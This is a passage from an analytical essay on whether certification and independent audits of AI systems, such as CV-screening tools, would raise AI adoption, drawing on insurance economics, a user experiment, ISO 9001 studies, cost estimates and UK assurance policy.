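An insurer's discount for certification may be small. In a hypothetical case, an uncertified screening tool has a 2% chance each year of causing a £500,000 claim, and a certified one has a 1% chance. The expected yearly cost falls from £10,000 to £5,000, so the insurer could cut the yearly premium by about £5,000. But it would also need evidence that certified tools are safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, it would need a year of claims data from about 2,300 certified tools and as many uncertified ones. Few insurers are likely to have that many comparable customers.

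Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, reaches a similar conclusion in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*. It expects insurance to increase demand for audits eventually, but warns that insurers first need better assurance to rely on. It also notes that insurance mainly covers legal liability.

#### Legal defence

*Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes how audit evidence can support lawsuits and regulatory enforcement. A vendor could use an audit to show a court that it had tested its model carefully. But if the audit found that the model unfairly rejected older applicants and the vendor released it anyway, the applicants' lawyers could use the report against it. A company that expects bad results may therefore prefer not to have an audit, unless the law requires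 one or a court would consider it careless not to have one.

### An experiment on choosing between AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, CHI 2026) adapts Akerlof's lemons argument to test whether information about quality changes how people use AI. Its 330 participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. In each of 30 rounds, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned immediately whether each answer was right and earned about ten US cents for each correct one.

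Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score. A third of the bad systems scored as high as the good ones, as a real product might if it did well on a benchmark but badly in use. Every system with a low score was bad.

The value of the score depends on how many bad systems there are. When six were bad, four of them had low scores. A participant who avoided those would choose among four good systems and two bad ones, and could expect an accuracy of:

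4/6 × 90% + 2/6 × 15% = 65%

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Bad systems out of ten | Expected accuracy, choosing at random | Expected accuracy, avoiding low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% |

The researchers expected, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. When six systems were bad, AI should therefore have been worth using only with the score.

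Seeing the score did not lead people to use AI significantly more often, whether three, six or nine of the systems were bad. It did lead them to choose better systems. In every ten rounds, those who saw the score got about 1.2 more answers right when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty. They used AI more than people with no information and got about three more answers right in every ten. Yet they let AI make only 58% of the decisions, although the good system would almost certainly have beaten their own judgement. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

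The experiment supports the idea that partial information changes which systems people use more than how much they use them. It did not test certification itself. There were no auditors who could make mistakes or take fees, the scores were free, and participants knew how often a high score was misleading. Prices were fixed and sellers could not leave, so the study could not show whether certification would bring good vendors back to a collapsed market. The participants were individuals earning small bonuses, whereas a company's decision may involve managers, lawyers and a budget.

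### The record of ISO 9001

AI management certificates are too new to have a long record. The nearest comparison is ISO 9001, a quality-management standard that dates from 1987 and has more than a million certificates worldwide. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation works and sets no minimum quality for the organisation's products.

David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California for *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). They matched companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. After adoption, the certified companies were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, the certified companies' sales, employment and average pay also grew faster.

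Matching was necessary because companies choose whether to get certified. Suppose there are 100 well-managed vendors whose sales grow by 10% a year and 100 badly managed ones whose sales grow by 4%, and a certificate has no effect on either. If 60 of the well-managed vendors and 20 of the others get certified, average growth is:

- Certified: (60 × 10% + 20 × 4%)/80 = 8.5%
- Uncertified: (40 × 10% + 80 × 4%)/120 = 6%

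The certificate appears to add 2.5 percentage points of growth, although it has no effect. Comparing companies of the same size and industry with similar past sales removes much of this error, but not the error from differences that the records do not show. For example, a company might seek certification because it has just hired a better manager or because a large customer has promised it an order, and it would then have grown faster even without the certificate.

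Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found stronger evidence that the certificate itself attracts buyers. In a 2006 study of American factories over 11 years, they found that certified factories grew faster and that better operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers, as the lemons argument predicts.

Even if certification causes a vendor to grow, it may not increase total sales. Suppose two vendors have 100 customers each, one gets certified, and ten customers switch to it. The certified vendor now has 110 customers and its rival has 90. A comparison would show a gap of 20 customers, but the number of companies using the product has not changed. The ISO 9001 studies are therefore good evidence that a vendor can benefit from certification, but weak evidence that a certificate for AI would lead more companies to use AI.

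### What certification costs

The table uses invented figures to illustrate who can afford an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The calculation starts with how long the two audit stages take, as estimated by Sigman, whose firm sells certification. It also assumes that a certifier charges £1,200 a day, the large company needs two auditors, and both companies have yearly surveillance visits.

| Cost over three years | Small vendor | Large vendor |
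|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | £300,000 | £400 million |
| Certifier's fees | £12,000 (10 days) | £64,800 (54 days) |
| Staff time | £49,000 | £280,000 |
| Total | £61,000 | £344,800 |
| Average yearly cost as a share of revenue | 6.8% | 0.03% |

The small vendor pays less in total but more than 200 times as much as a share of its revenue. Most of the cost is staff time for writing procedures, keeping records and preparing for visits, so lower auditor fees would help only a little. Neither company has yet paid for a system-level audit of its product.

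Whether a company is priced out also depends on how much profit the certificate brings in. If each new customer adds £30,000 of profit a year, one is enough to cover the small vendor's yearly cost of about £20,000. But the small vendor has only three customers, so gaining one means growing by a third. At the same cost, the vendor with 40 customers would need to grow by only 2.5%, and the savings from quicker questionnaires would cover more than half the cost even without a new customer.

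Delay can be as much of a problem as the price. The UK government cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that many firms decided against certification because of the cost, and that certification took six months to a year on average. In that time, the CV-screening vendor would release four to eight more versions of its model.

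Whole countries may also have difficulty paying for assurance. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) describes the particular difficulties developing countries face in building an assurance industry, and recommends that they share knowledge and pool resources. It suggests starting with assurance of organisations, which it describes as one of the easier steps. If foreign buyers required certificates before local certifiers existed, a good vendor in a poorer country could lose its export customers.

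### Why demand for assurance is weak

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which employs about 12,500 people. It names four weaknesses. The quality of the services is unclear, and none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance come from organisations accredited by UKAS. Assurance firms cannot find enough people with the right mix of technical and legal skills. Clients withhold information that auditors need. Research into new methods lacks money and places where developers and auditors can work together.

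In its roadmap, the government considered three remedies: certifying individual professionals, certifying auditing methods and accrediting assurance firms. It chose to begin with professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It promised a consortium that would spend its first year on a code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and a guide to the information they require. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. The fund equals about 1% of the market's yearly value and is mainly for the risks of highly capable AI, so it may do little for a company that audits hiring software.

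The government forecasts that the assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption, and it expects assurance to help remove them. But the forecast is not evidence that assurance increases adoption, because it assumes that adoption will grow.

Half a year after the roadmap, demand for AI assurance was still low. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* describes a workshop that Partnership on AI ran in Glasgow in March 2026 with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Among attendees, 52% named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Of the 76 who chose the most promising remedies, 46% picked legislation and 41% picked public registers of AI uses and incident reports. Fewer picked insurance or legal protection for companies with assured systems.

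Partnership on AI attributes weak demand for AI assurance to unclear regulation, fear of exposing company secrets, and limited knowledge of both AI's risks and what assurance can do. Similarly, people interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that companies had too little incentive to buy assurance without regulation and legal liability, according to Computer Weekly's *Use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. One interviewee suggested that compulsory audits would be the simplest way to build an assurance profession.

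Many of these people sell assurance or want more of it, so they have an incentive to think that buyers underrate it. Buyers may have judged correctly that the available audits are not worth the price. If certified tools sold much better than uncertified ones, vendors would probably be paying for certificates without a law requiring them. The harm to rejected applicants is a better argument for compulsory audits, because neither the vendor nor the employer bears that harm.

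Singapore has tried to build demand by showing companies what testing involves. In February 2025 its AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. The foundation reported in May that 17 companies and 16 testers had taken part. Participants found it hard to decide what to test, because the important risks differed between uses, and found that companies seldom had suitable test data. Testing only the final output could miss faults in earlier steps. Other AI models could help grade the answers, but people had to check the grading.

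These lessons are useful to anyone writing a standard, but the pilot could not show whether testing leads more companies to adopt AI. It had no comparison group, and the companies in it had already chosen to use AI.

### Fast growth without certificates

Meanwhile, companies are adopting AI quickly. The ONS found that the share of British firms with ten or more employees using it rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. In Finland, the share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) puts the German figure at 37%, with 73% of large firms and 33% of small ones using AI.

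Surveys of executives give higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The ONS explains that such surveys count any use in the company, while lower estimates tend to count use by particular workers or departments. Whichever measure is right, AI use grew while demand for independent assurance was low, so most of this growth probably happened without such assurance.

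Much of this use is not central to the business, though. Only 14% of businesses in the 2026 UK survey considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations, and text generation was the most common use. A manager who asks a chatbot to redraft an email can read the result before sending it, so has little need for an auditor. Companies may be more cautious about a system that rejects job applicants. If so, certification could still increase the use of AI for important decisions.

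The experience of American hospitals suggests that certification might not lead firms to adopt AI. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without waiting for an independent check, even though lives were at stake. An early audit might have revealed the model's poor accuracy and led those hospitals to use a better one or wait for one.

### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether certification increases adoption by giving audit results to some employers and not to others. They might choose 20 CV-screening tools, have independent auditors test them all, and recruit 700 employers that do not yet use one. A random half would see a catalogue with the audit results, including the failures, while the other half would see the same catalogue without the results. A year later, the researchers would record which employers had bought a tool and test how well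 each tool worked.

Randomly choosing which employers see the audit results should make the two groups similar in skills, budgets and need for a tool. If 30% of employers would normally buy one and seeing the results raised this to 40%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Counting purchases of every tool would avoid mistaking a switch between vendors for new adoption.

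Vendors of poor tools would have little reason to take part, so a large public buyer might have to require the audit for any tool listed in its catalogue. At £60,000 each, the 20 audits would cost £1.2 million. The UK government has said it may use its assurance fund for trials alongside its AI Adoption Hubs, and this trial would use about a ninth of the fund.

The researchers should report the number of purchases and the quality of the tools separately. Suppose 105 employers in each group bought a tool, but 84 of those with the audit results chose a good one, compared with 55 of those without. The audits would not have increased adoption, but 29 more employers would be using a good tool.
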